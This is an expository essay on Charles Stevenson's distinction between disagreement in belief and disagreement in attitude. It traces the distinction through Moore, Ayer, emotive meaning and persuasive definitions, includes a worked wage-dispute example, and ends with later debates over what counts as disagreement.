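# Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude: Charles Stevenson's distinction

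## The two kinds of disagreement and their origin in emotivism

The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson (1908–1979) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in his work on moral language. Two doctors who name different causes for the same illness disagree in belief, and at most one of them is right. Two friends who plan to dine together disagree in attitude if one is keen on a restaurant that the other dislikes. They may disagree even though they know the same things about the menu and the prices and neither is mistaken about anything. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually contain both kinds of disagreement, and that disagreement in attitude distinguishes them from scientific disputes.

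According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson turned from literature to philosophy at Cambridge, where he knew I. A. Richards, G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1935. He introduced the distinction in a 1937 paper in the journal *Mind* and treated it most fully in *Ethics and Language* (1944).

### What the definitions require

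Stevenson's collected papers, *Facts and Values* (1963), open with "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", a short essay written in 1941 and published in 1948 that contains his most compact definitions of the two kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when one believes some proposition *p*, the other believes not-*p* or something incompatible with *p*, and neither is content to let the other's belief go unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one has a favourable attitude to something, the other has an unfavourable or less favourable one, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Unlike opposed beliefs, which cannot both be true, neither of two opposed attitudes is false, but no outcome satisfies both.

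The words "less favourable" cover a diner who quite likes the proposed restaurant but prefers another. The two friends still disagree in attitude when they can eat in only one place.

Both definitions also require a wish to change the other person. The essay requires that neither party be content to leave the other unchanged, whereas in *Ethics and Language*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, only one of them needs a motive for altering or questioning the other's state. The looser version seems better, since a man may argue for years with a brother who is happy to differ. Where nobody has such a motive, Stevenson said that people merely differ. They may be too timid to make an issue of it, or think the other too set in his ways. Later critics have asked whether people who do not know of each other might still disagree. People can wish to change each other without wishing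 to win. Stevenson noted that each diner is normally willing to revise his own preference in the light of what his friend tells him.

For Stevenson, an attitude is any psychological disposition to be for or against something, such as love, hate, approval, preference or desire. He took the idea from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, with whom he worked closely at Harvard. Perry had called it "interest" in his *General Theory of Value* (1926), and in 1937 Stevenson still wrote of "disagreement in interest". He later switched to "attitude" because the word was clearer, without intending any change of doctrine.

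The distinction assumes that beliefs and attitudes are separate, which someone might doubt because they so often occur together. Stevenson answered with a chess example in *Ethics and Language*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. An expert opens weakly against a novice, and an onlooker wonders whether the expert believes the move is strong or knows it is weak and plays it out of charity. Whether the expert plays this opening will vary with his desire to win if his beliefs about the opening stay fixed, and with those beliefs if his desire stays fixed. Different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same move, so the onlooker cannot tell from the move alone which combination led to it.

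A belief and a want can vary independently, but this does not settle whether moral judgements belong with beliefs or with wants. Two people can also share a belief and want different things. John's mother does not want him to play football, because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

People can disagree about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. If Mr. A believes that most voters will favour a proposed tax and Mr. B believes that they will not, the two disagree in belief about the voters' attitudes, and a count of the votes would settle the dispute. They might both detest the tax. They might also agree exactly on how the electorate feels and still quarrel over whether to support the measure. Stevenson joked that people can likewise hold opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. Much of his case against earlier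 moral philosophers rests on this distinction.

### Moore's argument and two ways of answering it

Stevenson needed the distinction to escape an argument of Moore's. In *The Nature of Moral Philosophy* (1922), Moore argued against subjectivism, the view that a moral judgement is a statement about the speaker's own feelings. His example was Edward Westermarck, who held that to judge an action wrong is to judge that such actions tend to excite moral indignation in oneself.

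Moore objected that subjectivism rules out differences of opinion on moral questions, though people certainly appear to have them. On Westermarck's view, someone who calls an action wrong means that such actions tend to make her indignant, and someone who denies that it was wrong means that they do not tend to make him indignant. Both statements can be true, just as one person can truly say "I came from Cambridge to-day" while another truly says "I did not come from Cambridge to-day". If Westermarck was right, nobody ever differs in opinion from anybody else on a moral question, and everyone who thinks otherwise is making a mistake so gross that it is hard to believe anyone makes it. Moore thought this a very serious objection, though he was not satisfied that any of his arguments was conclusive.

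Stevenson restated the argument against a cruder definition, on which "good" means *desired by me*. He attributed this definition to Thomas Hobbes, with a warning about oversimplification. When one speaker says "This is good" and another answers "That isn't so; it's not good", the definition turns their exchange into "I desire this" and "That isn't so, for I don't". The speakers are then not contradicting each other, and could think they were only by confusing their pronouns.

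Moore concluded that both parties must mean the same characteristic by "wrong", which one says the action has and the other says it lacks. He was therefore a cognitivist, someone who holds that a moral judgement is a belief, which can be true or false. The subjectivist is a cognitivist too, and differs from Moore only over what the belief is about. So Moore used his argument to decide between two views on which any moral disagreement must be disagreement in belief.

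The English philosopher A. J. Ayer (1936) rejected that shared assumption in *Language, Truth and Logic*, where he defended an early form of emotivism, the theory that moral sentences mainly express and influence attitudes rather than describe facts. On Ayer's account, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. Ayer distinguished this view from subjectivism. A speaker can express disapproval without making any statement about his own feelings, just as a man can show boredom by his voice without stating that he is bored.

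Ayer saw that Moore's argument also applied to him. If "Thrift is a virtue" and "Thrift is a vice" state nothing, they cannot state incompatible things. He accepted this consequence and denied that it was absurd, because in his view people never really dispute about questions of value. Their apparent disputes about value, he held, concern facts: the agent's motive, the effects of the action, the special circumstances. We argue in the hope that an opponent who comes to see the facts as we do will feel as we do, and this usually works because most of our opponents had much the same upbringing. When it fails, we stop arguing and, Ayer said, resort to abuse. He challenged doubters to construct even an imaginary argument about value that did not reduce to one about fact.

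This reply is somewhat odd, because a few pages earlier Ayer had allowed that someone else may disagree with him about stealing, in the sense of having different feelings about it, and may quarrel with him over it. He did not count the quarrel as a dispute because, in his view, neither person contradicts the other.

Stevenson counted a clash of attitudes as disagreement. He agreed with Moore that people really do disagree about what is good, and with Ayer that the disagreement need not be between two propositions. His 1937 example is two people planning an evening. One says "Let's go to a cinema tonight", and the other answers that he doesn't want to and proposes the symphony. Neither suggestion is true or false, but Stevenson called this disagreement "in a perfectly conventional sense" because each person is trying to redirect what the other wants. Moore had wrongly inferred "they differ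 in opinion" from "they disagree", overlooking disagreement in attitude. *Classical Emotivism* (Oya, 2019) notes that in his second edition Ayer admitted that his theory needed a more detailed analysis of particular ethical judgements, and credited Stevenson with having supplied it.

Both men's theories belong to non-cognitivism, the family of views on which a moral judgement consists at least partly in an attitude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* uses a stricter definition, on which a non-cognitivist theory implies that ethical sentences are neither true nor false. This definition fits Ayer well but the later Stevenson poorly, because by 1963 Stevenson was willing to call ethical judgements true. He held that a person who answers "that is true" to a moral remark is repeating the remark and so expressing the same attitude. Oya objects that this is neither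 the ordinary nor the interesting sense of truth.

### Three requirements for "good"

In his 1937 paper "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms", Stevenson identified three requirements that people expect the typical ethical sense of "good" to meet, and he thought them perfectly sensible. Only one of them came from Moore's argument. Stevenson then used the requirements against what he called interest theories, which define "good" in terms of somebody's desires or approval.

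People must be able to disagree intelligently about whether a thing is good. Hobbes's definition does not allow this, for the reason just given. Nor does defining "good" as *desired by my community*, because speakers from two different communities would each be describing what their own community desires, and so would not contradict each other.

Goodness must also have what Stevenson called "a magnetism". Anyone who recognises that a thing is good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favour. This excludes the definition he loosely attributed to David Hume, that "good" means *approved by most people*. A person can recognise that most people approve of something without becoming more inclined to act in its favour.

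Finally, scientific method alone must not be able to establish that a thing is good. Every traditional interest theory fails this requirement. On Hobbes's definition, a speaker could prove a moral judgement by showing that he had made no mistake about his own desires, and on Hume's he could prove it by taking a vote. Stevenson tried a more careful version, on which the good is what most people *would* approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. He concluded that a vote would still settle what is good, only after people had this knowledge. Someone of aristocratic temper could accept the result and deny that it had anything to do with goodness, so the definition presupposed democratic ideals. Stevenson also appealed to Moore's "open question", the point that whatever scientifically knowable properties a thing has, one can still sensibly ask whether it is good.

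Stevenson kept the link between "good" and people's interests but dropped the assumption that a speaker who calls something good is describing those interests. In his view, the speaker is mostly trying to change or strengthen them. He compared the difference between the two accounts to that between "describing a desert and irrigating it". He gave the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is a good thing. If the man meant only that he approved of war, everyone would believe him and he would have no need to grow so heated. If he meant that most people approved, he would have to back down when a survey proved him wrong. Instead, he would probably insist more strongly because he would have more people to persuade.

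The example is a strong objection to theories on which moral speakers report attitudes. It is a much weaker objection to Moore, who could say that the munitions maker is asserting a falsehood about a quite different kind of quality. Stevenson foresaw that some readers would want a special truth of that sort, one that reason grasps independently of experience. He answered in 1937 that he did not understand what such a truth would be about. In the later essay he added an argument from economy, that emotive meaning and disagreement in attitude already separate ethics from science without a "nonnatural" quality. These replies are not enough to persuade a reader who finds Moore's quality intelligible.

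### Emotive meaning and the "I approve" model

Stevenson found in a passage of Ogden and Richards's *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923) the beginning of an explanation of how a word like "good" can influence people other than by conveying information. Ogden and Richards observed that saying "This is red" adds something to the bare reference to *this*, while saying "This is good", in the special ethical sense, adds nothing to it. In this "purely emotive use", the words serve only as a sign of the speaker's attitude, and perhaps evoke similar attitudes in others or incite them to act.

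Stevenson made the idea more exact by first distinguishing a word's meaning from the purpose for which someone uses it on a particular occasion. A man who tells a visiting neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be passing on news, hinting that the visitor should leave or seeking sympathy, but his words mean the same thing in each case. Emotive meaning is a persistent tendency that a word acquires over the history of its use. Stevenson remarked that it would be hard, for example, to express merriment with the word "alas". By 1963 he preferred to define emotive meaning as a tendency to give direct expression to the speaker's feelings or attitudes and to evoke corresponding ones in hearers.

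Such tendencies cling to words even when a speaker would rather they did not. Take a guest who was bored all evening and tells his hostess that he enjoyed himself. He has said what he believes to be false, intending her to believe it, which is the usual description of a lie. Most people would still hesitate to say that he "lied to her", because the phrase sounds like a reproach whether or not they intend one. (The same stubbornness makes possible what Stevenson called persuasive definitions, which keep a word's praise or blame and change what it describes.)

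Stevenson only partly followed Ogden and Richards. He held that ethical terms are not purely emotive like "hurrah", since they usually convey some beliefs too, though different ones for different speakers. When one person says "this is good" and another says "no, it is bad", the beliefs they express may turn out to be compatible once they explain themselves. But the praise and the condemnation remain opposed throughout, so the disagreement in attitude is clear from the first exchange.

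Stevenson modeled this structure in *Ethics and Language* by treating "This is good" as meaning "I approve of this; do so as well." The declarative half represents descriptive meaning, and the imperative half represents emotive meaning. On this model, one of Moore's two speakers says "I approve of this; do so as well," and the other says "I disapprove of this; do so as well." The two declaratives are compatible, as Moore said, but nobody can comply with both imperatives.

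Readers have often taken this formula for Stevenson's theory, despite his warnings. As early as 1937, discussing a version with "like" in place of "approve", he called it "certainly not accurate", because a command appeals to the hearer's conscious effort and no one can come to like a thing just by trying. An ethical sentence works more by suggestion. It directs attention to the object and away from the hearer's own wishes, and leaves room for a counter-suggestion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the imperative "too blunt an instrument" in *Ethics and Language* and complained that it makes the speaker sound like someone out to spread fixed aims without reconsidering them.

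The declarative half of the model also has faults. Suppose that Smith calls paying compliments good because he believes that it builds healthy self-esteem, and Jones calls it bad because he believes that it breeds conceit. They disagree in belief, but the model reduces their statements to "I approve" and "I disapprove", which do not express that disagreement. Stevenson therefore added a second pattern of analysis. In this pattern, "This is good" ascribes certain qualities to the thing, which differ from speaker to speaker, and the word "good" can still express approval and invite it.

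## How beliefs and attitudes interact in a dispute

Stevenson used an argument over pay to show how the two kinds of disagreement combine. A union representative says that a company's workers ought to earn more, and the company's representative answers that they ought to get no more than they do now. The two disagree in attitude, since the union is for higher wages and the company is against them. They probably disagree in belief too, perhaps about how much the cost of living has risen and how badly the workers are suffering, or about whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

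Stevenson held that, even when factual questions take up the whole argument, the disagreement in attitude predominates because it determines which facts are relevant and when the argument is over.

### Relevance and the end of the argument

Suppose the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will reply that this is true but irrelevant. According to Stevenson, the fact is irrelevant because learning about wages paid so long ago, in such different circumstances, is unlikely to change what either side wants now. The cost of living and the company's finances are relevant because learning more about them might do so.

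If the company comes to favour the higher wage, the union will stop pressing its figures on living costs, even if the company still rejects them. The union may use the figures again in the next round of talks or for the newspapers. But if the parties agree on every fact that either has raised and still want different wages, neither will feel that they have settled anything. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, or go to arbitration if both would rather risk an unfavourable ruling than stay deadlocked. By contrast, doctors arguing about the cause of an illness would not answer their question by agreeing on the treatment.

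This account of how arguments end is less convincing if the company gives in only because it fears a strike. The talks are over and the company now favours paying the higher wage, but its representative may still deny that the workers had any right to the money. In a 1950 essay, Stevenson separated "peculiarly moral" attitudes, shown in feelings such as guilt and indignation, from ordinary preferences. He could therefore say that the company's preference had changed and its moral attitude had not. But he doubted that the distinction mattered much. He suspected that if a monk is sure he ought to be chaste but his other desires constantly win, we will care less about his moral code than about his preferences. The wage dispute suggests that the distinction matters more than Stevenson thought, since the quarrel is likely to resume once the threat of a strike has passed.

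### How far facts can settle a dispute

A child who learns that a live coal burns no longer wants to touch it. Stevenson explained such changes by the familiar psychological principle that if someone approves of Y and comes to believe that X causes Y, he will approve of X more strongly. The new belief changes his attitude to X by connecting it with the attitude he already had to Y. For example, a manager who learns that a raise would keep experienced staff will favor it more only if he wants to keep them. People care about many kinds of consequences, so beliefs from any of the sciences may bear on a moral question.

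On Stevenson's view, scientific methods can end a dispute about values only as far as shared beliefs produce shared attitudes. He thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, with no error in their reasoning and no evidence overlooked, and still disagree in attitude, perhaps because their temperaments, early training or social positions differed. He declined to say how likely this was.

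Stevenson thought the opposite assumption, that complete agreement in belief always brings agreement in attitude, was useful as a working rule. People who make it keep looking for the beliefs on which they differ, and may find that one of these differences caused their disagreement in attitude. But he thought nothing known at the time made the assumption even probable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yale denied Stevenson tenure, apparently because he had concluded in *Ethics and Language*, at a time of wartime atrocities, that some ethical disputes may be rationally irresolvable. In 1949 the philosopher Brand Blanshard warned that general acceptance of strong emotivism would be "an international disaster".

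Stevenson's best answer was that other theories face the same uncertainty. Suppose a philosopher defines "good" in a way that lets science prove that something is good. People might accept the proof and want to destroy the thing even more as a result. Stevenson thought nobody would be interested in an ethics that had no influence on what people favour. To avoid this, the philosopher must also ask whether people who share beliefs will come to approve of the same things, and he does not know the answer either. Moore could still reply that a proof would show which party was mistaken, even if it changed nobody's conduct. Stevenson's answer therefore works better against someone who expects a theory of ethics to produce agreement than against someone who expects it only to show who is right.

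### Reasons, persuasion and persuasive definitions

The union can try to change the company's attitude by presenting facts or by making a rousing speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson called the first method reason and the second persuasion in *Ethics and Language*. He defined a reason as any factual statement that a speaker "considers likely to alter attitudes". Persuasion uses language in other ways, such as emotive words, metaphor, rhythm or repetition. He left aside force and bribery, which also change attitudes but need not involve language. The encyclopedia's examples of persuasion include Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream". In a less obvious example, a speaker says that Jones did the right thing and, when asked why, answers that Jones did his duty. The answer sounds like a reason, but it only repeats the praise without adding a fact.

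Stevenson holds that a factual reason neither entails a moral judgement nor makes it probable. It can only help to cause the attitude that the judgement expresses. Unlike a persuasive tone of voice, a reason works through a belief, which ordinary evidence can test. In a wage dispute, for example, if the union's figures on living costs are wrong, the company can show it.

Definitions can also persuade, and Stevenson called those that do "persuasive definitions". He imagined a community in which "culture" at first meant wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. People admired these things, and the word came to express admiration. They then began to use it as a compliment for anyone who had some of the same qualities, so its descriptive meaning became vague. Then a man who cared little for mere reading announced that the real meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. Nobody had used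 the word in exactly that sense before, but his hearers were used to admiring whatever they called culture. If they accepted his definition, they would tend to admire sensitive people more and merely well-read people less.

When a speaker redefines a word to change his hearers' attitudes, the word's vagueness helps him, because the change seems natural and they do not notice that he is influencing them. The words "real" and "true" are often a sign that someone is redefining a word in this way. Stevenson quoted a character in an Aldous Huxley novel who mocks the brewers' trade papers for praising "true temperance", meaning a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

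The parties to a pay dispute could define "fair" in different ways. The union might say that a truly fair wage is one that can support a family, and the company that it is whatever other firms pay for the same work. Each definition attaches the praise in "fair" to a different fact. The parties might agree about what a family needs and what other firms pay, and still have a disagreement about which wage to call fair that no dictionary would settle.

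The choice between persuasive definitions need not be arbitrary, and making one is not always wrong. When nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", they used a narrow sense of the word to deny him an honour, but they may also have been pointing out real differences between his work and that of Shakespeare or Milton. Stevenson said that readers deciding whether to go along with the critics would need to know both Pope's works and their own minds. A persuasive definition can thus include a reason for the attitude it encourages, and a listener can accept the distinction it draws without sharing that attitude.

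### Brandt's objection

Stevenson's definition of a reason seems too broad. His colleague Richard Brandt made this objection in 1950 with an example about socialized medicine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A man turns against the policy because he realises that his favourite club would expel him if he ever expressed approval of it. On the emotive theory, Brandt said, this thought is as ethically relevant as any other consideration because it changed the man's attitude, whereas we ordinarily think that some of the beliefs that sway people are plainly irrelevant.

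Stevenson replied in the same year that calling a reason relevant sometimes means that it *ought* to make a difference. Most people would call the man's club irrelevant in this sense, because they think it ought not to influence his judgement. This is itself a value judgement. Stevenson was trying to understand such judgements, not make them, so his theory did not imply that the club was a good reason.

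Stevenson developed this reply in a 1962 address. One of his examples is a man who has taken a bribe and says he did nothing wrong, since many of his associates did the same. We answer that this does not justify him. Stevenson argued that our answer, which sounds like a criticism of the man's logic, is an ordinary moral judgement that taking a bribe is no less wrong when others do it too. The same goes for a theorist who says that the only reason sufficient to justify calling something good is that it leads to the general happiness. He is simply a utilitarian, even if he presents his claim as a neutral rule of method.

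On Stevenson's analysis, every claim that a reason justifies a judgement is itself a value judgement, so it may need a further reason, and so on without end. Stevenson answered that this regress troubles only someone who begins by distrusting all his attitudes at once. In ordinary life we start with attitudes we trust and use reasons to redirect them.

The reply also improves on Stevenson's explanation of relevance in the wage dispute. He had said that the company's point about wages fifty years ago is irrelevant because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. But suppose the union's representative sees the comparison persuading a mediator. The representative will then call it irrelevant even more loudly. He can see that it is having an effect, so he means that it ought not to have one. Stevenson had used the same kind of argument against theories on which the munitions maker who praises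 war is merely reporting that people approve of it.

The reply does not explain what gives judgements of relevance their authority. The man in Brandt's example may realise that the club has swayed him and think that it should not have. Stevenson can say that he now has two attitudes, one against socialized medicine and another against the way he came to oppose it. But most people would say that the second attitude shows something wrong with the first, rather than just competing with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Stevenson did not discuss in detail how to understand judgements about what is a good reason for what. Later philosophers have taken up the problem. For example, *Reasons, inescapability and persuasion* (Sinclair 2016) proposes a theory of statements about moral reasons that is meant to explain how such reasons can be inescapable.

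### When attitudes shape beliefs

In Stevenson's account of how reasons work, a change in belief leads to a change in attitude. Psychologists have also found influence in the opposite direction. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied moral dilemmas such as capital punishment, where people may think an act wrong in itself but expect it to do some good. The more immoral people judged an act to be, apart from its consequences, the less likely they thought it was to bring benefits. This correlation does not show which judgement influenced the other. In a further experiment, however, people read essays arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays changed readers' beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks, although they contained no information about either.

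In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use "factualization" to mean constructing seemingly factual justifications for moral evaluations. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that the tendency to conflate what is moral with what is practical worsens political conflict, because groups with different values come to hold different factual beliefs too.

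If attitudes influence beliefs in a wage dispute, union members who think a raise is just may underestimate the risk that it will lead to job losses, and managers who think it unjust may overestimate that risk. Better figures will help less if each side's attitude affects how it interprets them. An onlooker also cannot conclude that the parties disagree about the raise because they disagree about the risk.

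### Exchanging beliefs and attitudes

In his chess example, Stevenson varied the expert's beliefs and desires one at a time. One can do the same with two parties to a dispute by giving one of them either the other's beliefs or the other's attitudes and checking whether their conclusion changes. If it does, the swapped beliefs or attitudes include a crux, a point on which changing the person's mind would change their conclusion. This test is an illustration, not Stevenson's own method, and it simplifies attitudes to numerical weights.

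Let *q* be a party's estimate of the chance that a raise will cost jobs, and let *k* be how bad the party judges the job losses to be relative to the benefit of the raise. If that benefit counts as 1, the expected loss is *qk*, and the party favours the raise if *qk* is below 1. The table gives *qk* for each party in three cases, first with its own numbers and then with one number taken from the other side.

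| Case | Party | *q* | *k* | Own *qk* | With the other's *q* | With the other's *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Union | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4, for | 2.4, against | 0.4, for |
| 1 | Company | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4, against | 0.4, for | 2.4, against |
| 2 | Union | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6, for | 0.6, for | 1.5, against |
| 2 | Company | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5, against | 1.5, against | 0.6, for |
| 3 | Union | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2, for | 1.2, against | 1.2, against |
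| 3 | Company | 0.6 | 12 | 7.2, against | 1.2, against | 1.2, against |

In the first case, the parties care equally about job losses and disagree only about how likely they are. If either side accepted the other's estimate, it would change its verdict, so a good economic study might end the dispute. In the second case, they agree about the risk, and only a change in attitude would bring them to agree on a verdict. This is a small example of what Stevenson thought possible, that people can share the relevant beliefs and still disagree.

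In the third case the parties differ in both respects. The union would turn against the raise if it accepted either the company's estimate of the risk or the company's view of how bad job losses are. The company would support the raise only if it accepted both the union's estimate and the union's view. The test must therefore be applied to both parties, because someone who tested only the union would conclude that each difference was decisive, and someone who tested only the company would conclude that neither was.

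Even then, it shows only whether accepting the other side's position would be enough. With *k* at 12, the company would favour the raise if it put the risk below one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. The union's estimate is 10 per cent. Evidence could still win the company over, but only by showing that the raise was safer than the union believes.

The test also assumes that one can change a belief without changing the attitude. Liu and Ditto's results suggest that people may find this hard, even in imagination. It is also hard to decide what counts as an attitude. The company may set *k* at 12 partly because it believes that workers who lose their jobs will not find others. If the union showed that most of them would soon be hired elsewhere, the company's *k* might fall, and what looked like a difference in attitude would turn out to rest partly on a belief.

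## Whether opposed attitudes amount to disagreement

The union and the company in Stevenson's wage dispute could want different things without either being mistaken. A critic may grant this and still deny that they disagree. Someone who likes liquorice differs only in taste from someone who dislikes it, and two drivers who want the same parking space are competing, not disagreeing. On this view, Stevenson applied the word "disagreement", which describes conflicts of opinion, to conflicts of interest.

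### What Moore conceded

In *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a volume of critical essays edited by Paul Arthur Schilpp, Stevenson suggested that Moore could not understand how people might disagree without holding incompatible opinions. Moore, whose argument against subjectivism Stevenson had tried to escape, denied this in his reply in the same volume. If one person at a party says "Let's play poker" and another says "No; let's listen to a record", he wrote, we can quite properly say that they disagree. But it had not occurred to him that two people arguing over whether Brutus was right to stab Caesar might disagree only in that way.

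Moore therefore accepted that a clash of attitudes can be a disagreement. He also admitted that his old argument was inconclusive, because it assumed that the two speakers' moral assertions were logically incompatible, and this was not certain. He now had some inclination to think they were compatible and some inclination to think his old view was true, and he did not know which inclination was stronger.

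Moore complained that Stevenson had given no positive reason for his view. Moore had at least one reason for the opposing view, which was that two people *seem* to contradict each other when one says an action was right and the other says it was not. Stevenson could answer that we mistake opposed attitudes for opposed opinions, and Moore did not see how to settle the matter.

Moore said that if he gave up his old view, he would be inclined to go further than Stevenson. A man who says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday implies, but does not assert, that he believes it. In the same way, someone who calls Brutus's action right may imply that he approves of it without asserting that he does. His sentence might then amount only to "Do approve of Brutus' stabbing of Caesar!" This drops the declarative half of Stevenson's "I approve of this; do so as well" and keeps the imperative half, where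 the two speakers clashed.

Stevenson convinced Moore that one argument in Moore's *Ethics* (1912) was a "sheer mistake". Moore had argued that if moral judgements report the speaker's feelings, the same action is sometimes both right and wrong. This does not follow. If "wrong" means that the speaker disapproves, someone who disapproves of an action speaks truly when he says "It was wrong". But if I repeat his words, I am talking about my own disapproval, and his feelings do not make my statement true.

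### Disagreeing with a stranger

Michael Ridge objected in 2013 to Stevenson's requirement that at least one party want to change the other's attitude. People can surely disagree without knowing of each other's existence. In John MacFarlane's example, quoted in Bernard's *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists* (2025), the ancient Greeks and Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead even before travellers such as Herodotus told them that they did.

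The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Stevenson with a distinction that Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne drew in 2009, between being in a state of disagreement and engaging in the activity of disagreeing. The Greeks and the Indians were in the state but did not engage in the activity. Stevenson wanted to understand how people deal with moral problems, so he naturally concentrated on the activity. People can also engage in the activity without being in the state. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), imagine two people who believe the same thing, one of whom denies it in conversation out of politeness.

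Stevenson's wording does not quite settle whether he had this distinction in mind. At one point in *Ethics and Language* he contrasts disagreeing with merely differing, as if people with no motive to change each other did not disagree. Later he describes people who have let their differences rest, and says that the need for concerted action may give them motives to turn "disagreement in attitude to agreement", so he applies the word "disagreement" to people who are not yet arguing. The encyclopedia's reading is charitable, and Stevenson could accept it without giving up anything he needed.

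This does leave the state of disagreement without a definition. Dropping the requirement of a motive leaves only the condition that the two attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Even the Greeks and the Indians meet this condition only if each people cares how the other treats its own dead. If each cares only about its own funerals, both can have what they want.

### Two runners

Suppose two runners in a race each want to win outright. Only one can, so their desires cannot both be satisfied, but it is hard to name anything they disagree about. Each may think the other is right to want to win, and would feel cheated if the other did not try. Bernard makes the same point about two tennis players. Stevenson's motive requirement correctly rules out disagreement here, since neither player wants to alter the other's ambition, but it gives the wrong result for the Greeks and the Indians.

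*Chapter 6* (2014), part of an online symposium on Ridge's book *Impassioned Belief*, summarises his other counterexamples. In one, a supporter of Wolverhampton Wanderers wants the team to win and someone else wants it to lose. In another, a dog wants a walk and its owner wants a quiet evening. These conflicts fit the criterion, but few people would confidently call them disagreements. Nor do two people disagree merely because they fantasise about incompatible things, so incompatible contents are not in general enough for disagreement.

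The criterion also misses some disagreements. In an example from Allan Gibbard, Brutus and Caesar both want Caesar to go to the Senate on the Ides of March, Brutus because he plans to kill Caesar there. Brutus can still judge that Caesar, given Caesar's own interests, ought to stay at home. The two men then disagree about what Caesar should do, even though the same event would satisfy both their desires.

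Stevenson's diners differ from the runners because they have a single decision to make together, while each runner makes a separate one. Simon Blackburn gave a similar example to the diners in 1998, which Bernard quotes. If Blackburn wants to permit smoking in the house and his wife wants to forbid it, only one of these attitudes can be put into practice. Blackburn thought of ethical discussion as settling what to do in a house that we all share. This view fits the evening at the cinema or the symphony, and the wage dispute, but it fits the Greeks and the Indians badly because they had no joint decision to make.

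### Plans and advice

Gibbard treated a judgement about what someone should do as a plan for what to do in that person's situation. Brutus plans to lure Caesar to the Senate, but his plan for the case in which he is Caesar is to stay at home. Caesar's plan for the same case is to go. The two plans prescribe different actions for the same situation, so Brutus and Caesar disagree in plan.

This account also correctly implies that the runners do not disagree. Each plans to run hard whether he is the first runner or the second, so they have the same plans for both positions, although only one of them can win.

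The difficulty is explaining why different plans for one situation amount to a disagreement. Brutus will never be Caesar, and if he somehow were, Caesar would not be there to carry out the other plan. Gibbard answered by considering one person over time. Someone who changes her plans needs to treat her earlier plan as one she now rejects. If she regarded it as merely different, it would still be open to her, and she could never settle on anything. When she consults other people, she has a similar reason to treat their plans this way, because they may have thought of something she missed.

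Ridge objected that this argument depends too much on whether consultation is useful. Two people who each regard the other as hopeless at planning may see no point in discussion, but they still disagree, perhaps more deeply than people who do consult each other. He also suggested that if the need is only practical, we could meet it by pretending to disagree.

Two people can also have incompatible plans without disagreeing. Bernard gives an example from Graham Bex-Priestley and Yonatan Shemmer. Two friends agree that whoever reaches the ice-cream shop first will order the same flavour for both, and neither minds which. One plans to order vanilla and the other chocolate. Their plans for what to order if they arrive first are incompatible, but the friends do not disagree about ice cream.

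Ridge replaced plans with advice. On his account, two people disagree in prescription about what someone should do in given circumstances if they would advise that person to do things he could not rationally combine, assuming they were honest, fully candid and not hypocritical. They need not give the advice, or even know each other. Brutus, if he were candid, would tell Caesar to stay at home. The runners would both advise each runner to try to win. The friends would say the flavour does not matter.

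This definition handles more of the cases than Stevenson's, but it may explain things in the wrong order. A contributor to the symposium objected that people would give conflicting advice *because* they disagree, so their disagreement cannot consist in giving that advice. According to Bernard, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer questioned the word "non-hypocrisy". If it means that people must advise what they would do in the other's circumstances, Ridge's account is once more close to Gibbard's, and Ridge must again explain why a difference in plan matters.

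James Dreier raised a further problem about permissions. If Ann thinks Dan must apologise and Bob thinks he need not, they disagree, but Bob would not advise Dan against apologising. In the symposium, Ridge granted that he should have discussed the case more. He suggested that Bob's candid advice would be to apologise or not, as Dan pleases, and that nobody could coherently adopt both this plan and Ann's. He admitted that this needed work, because Dan can follow both pieces of advice by apologising. The case is also a problem for joint satisfaction, since an apology gives Ann what she wants and does not thwart Bob. Stevenson's definition arguably does better, because it counts a "less favourable" attitude as opposed.

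### More than one relation

MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) separates several relations that people call disagreement. In one, I cannot adopt your attitude without giving up my own. In another, the two attitudes cannot both be satisfied. In a third, they cannot both be accurate. Two attitudes can stand in one of these relations without standing in the others. The runners share an attitude in the sense that each wants to win, and they conflict only because they cannot both do so. If I want to be famous and you want to stay unknown, neither of us could adopt the other's wish while keeping our own, but we can both get what we want. The diners cannot jointly carry out their proposals, and neither diner could coherently settle on both restaurants for the same dinner, so theirs is a stronger case of disagreement than the runners'.

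The third relation depends on MacFarlane's theory of relative truth. In his chapter *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, ten-year-old Joey loves fish sticks and says that they are tasty, but at twenty he no longer likes them. On MacFarlane's theory, the truth of what Joey said depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it, so he must now take it back, though he did nothing wrong in saying it. Two people who dispute whether fish sticks are tasty may each be right by their own tastes, but they are not both right by any single taste.

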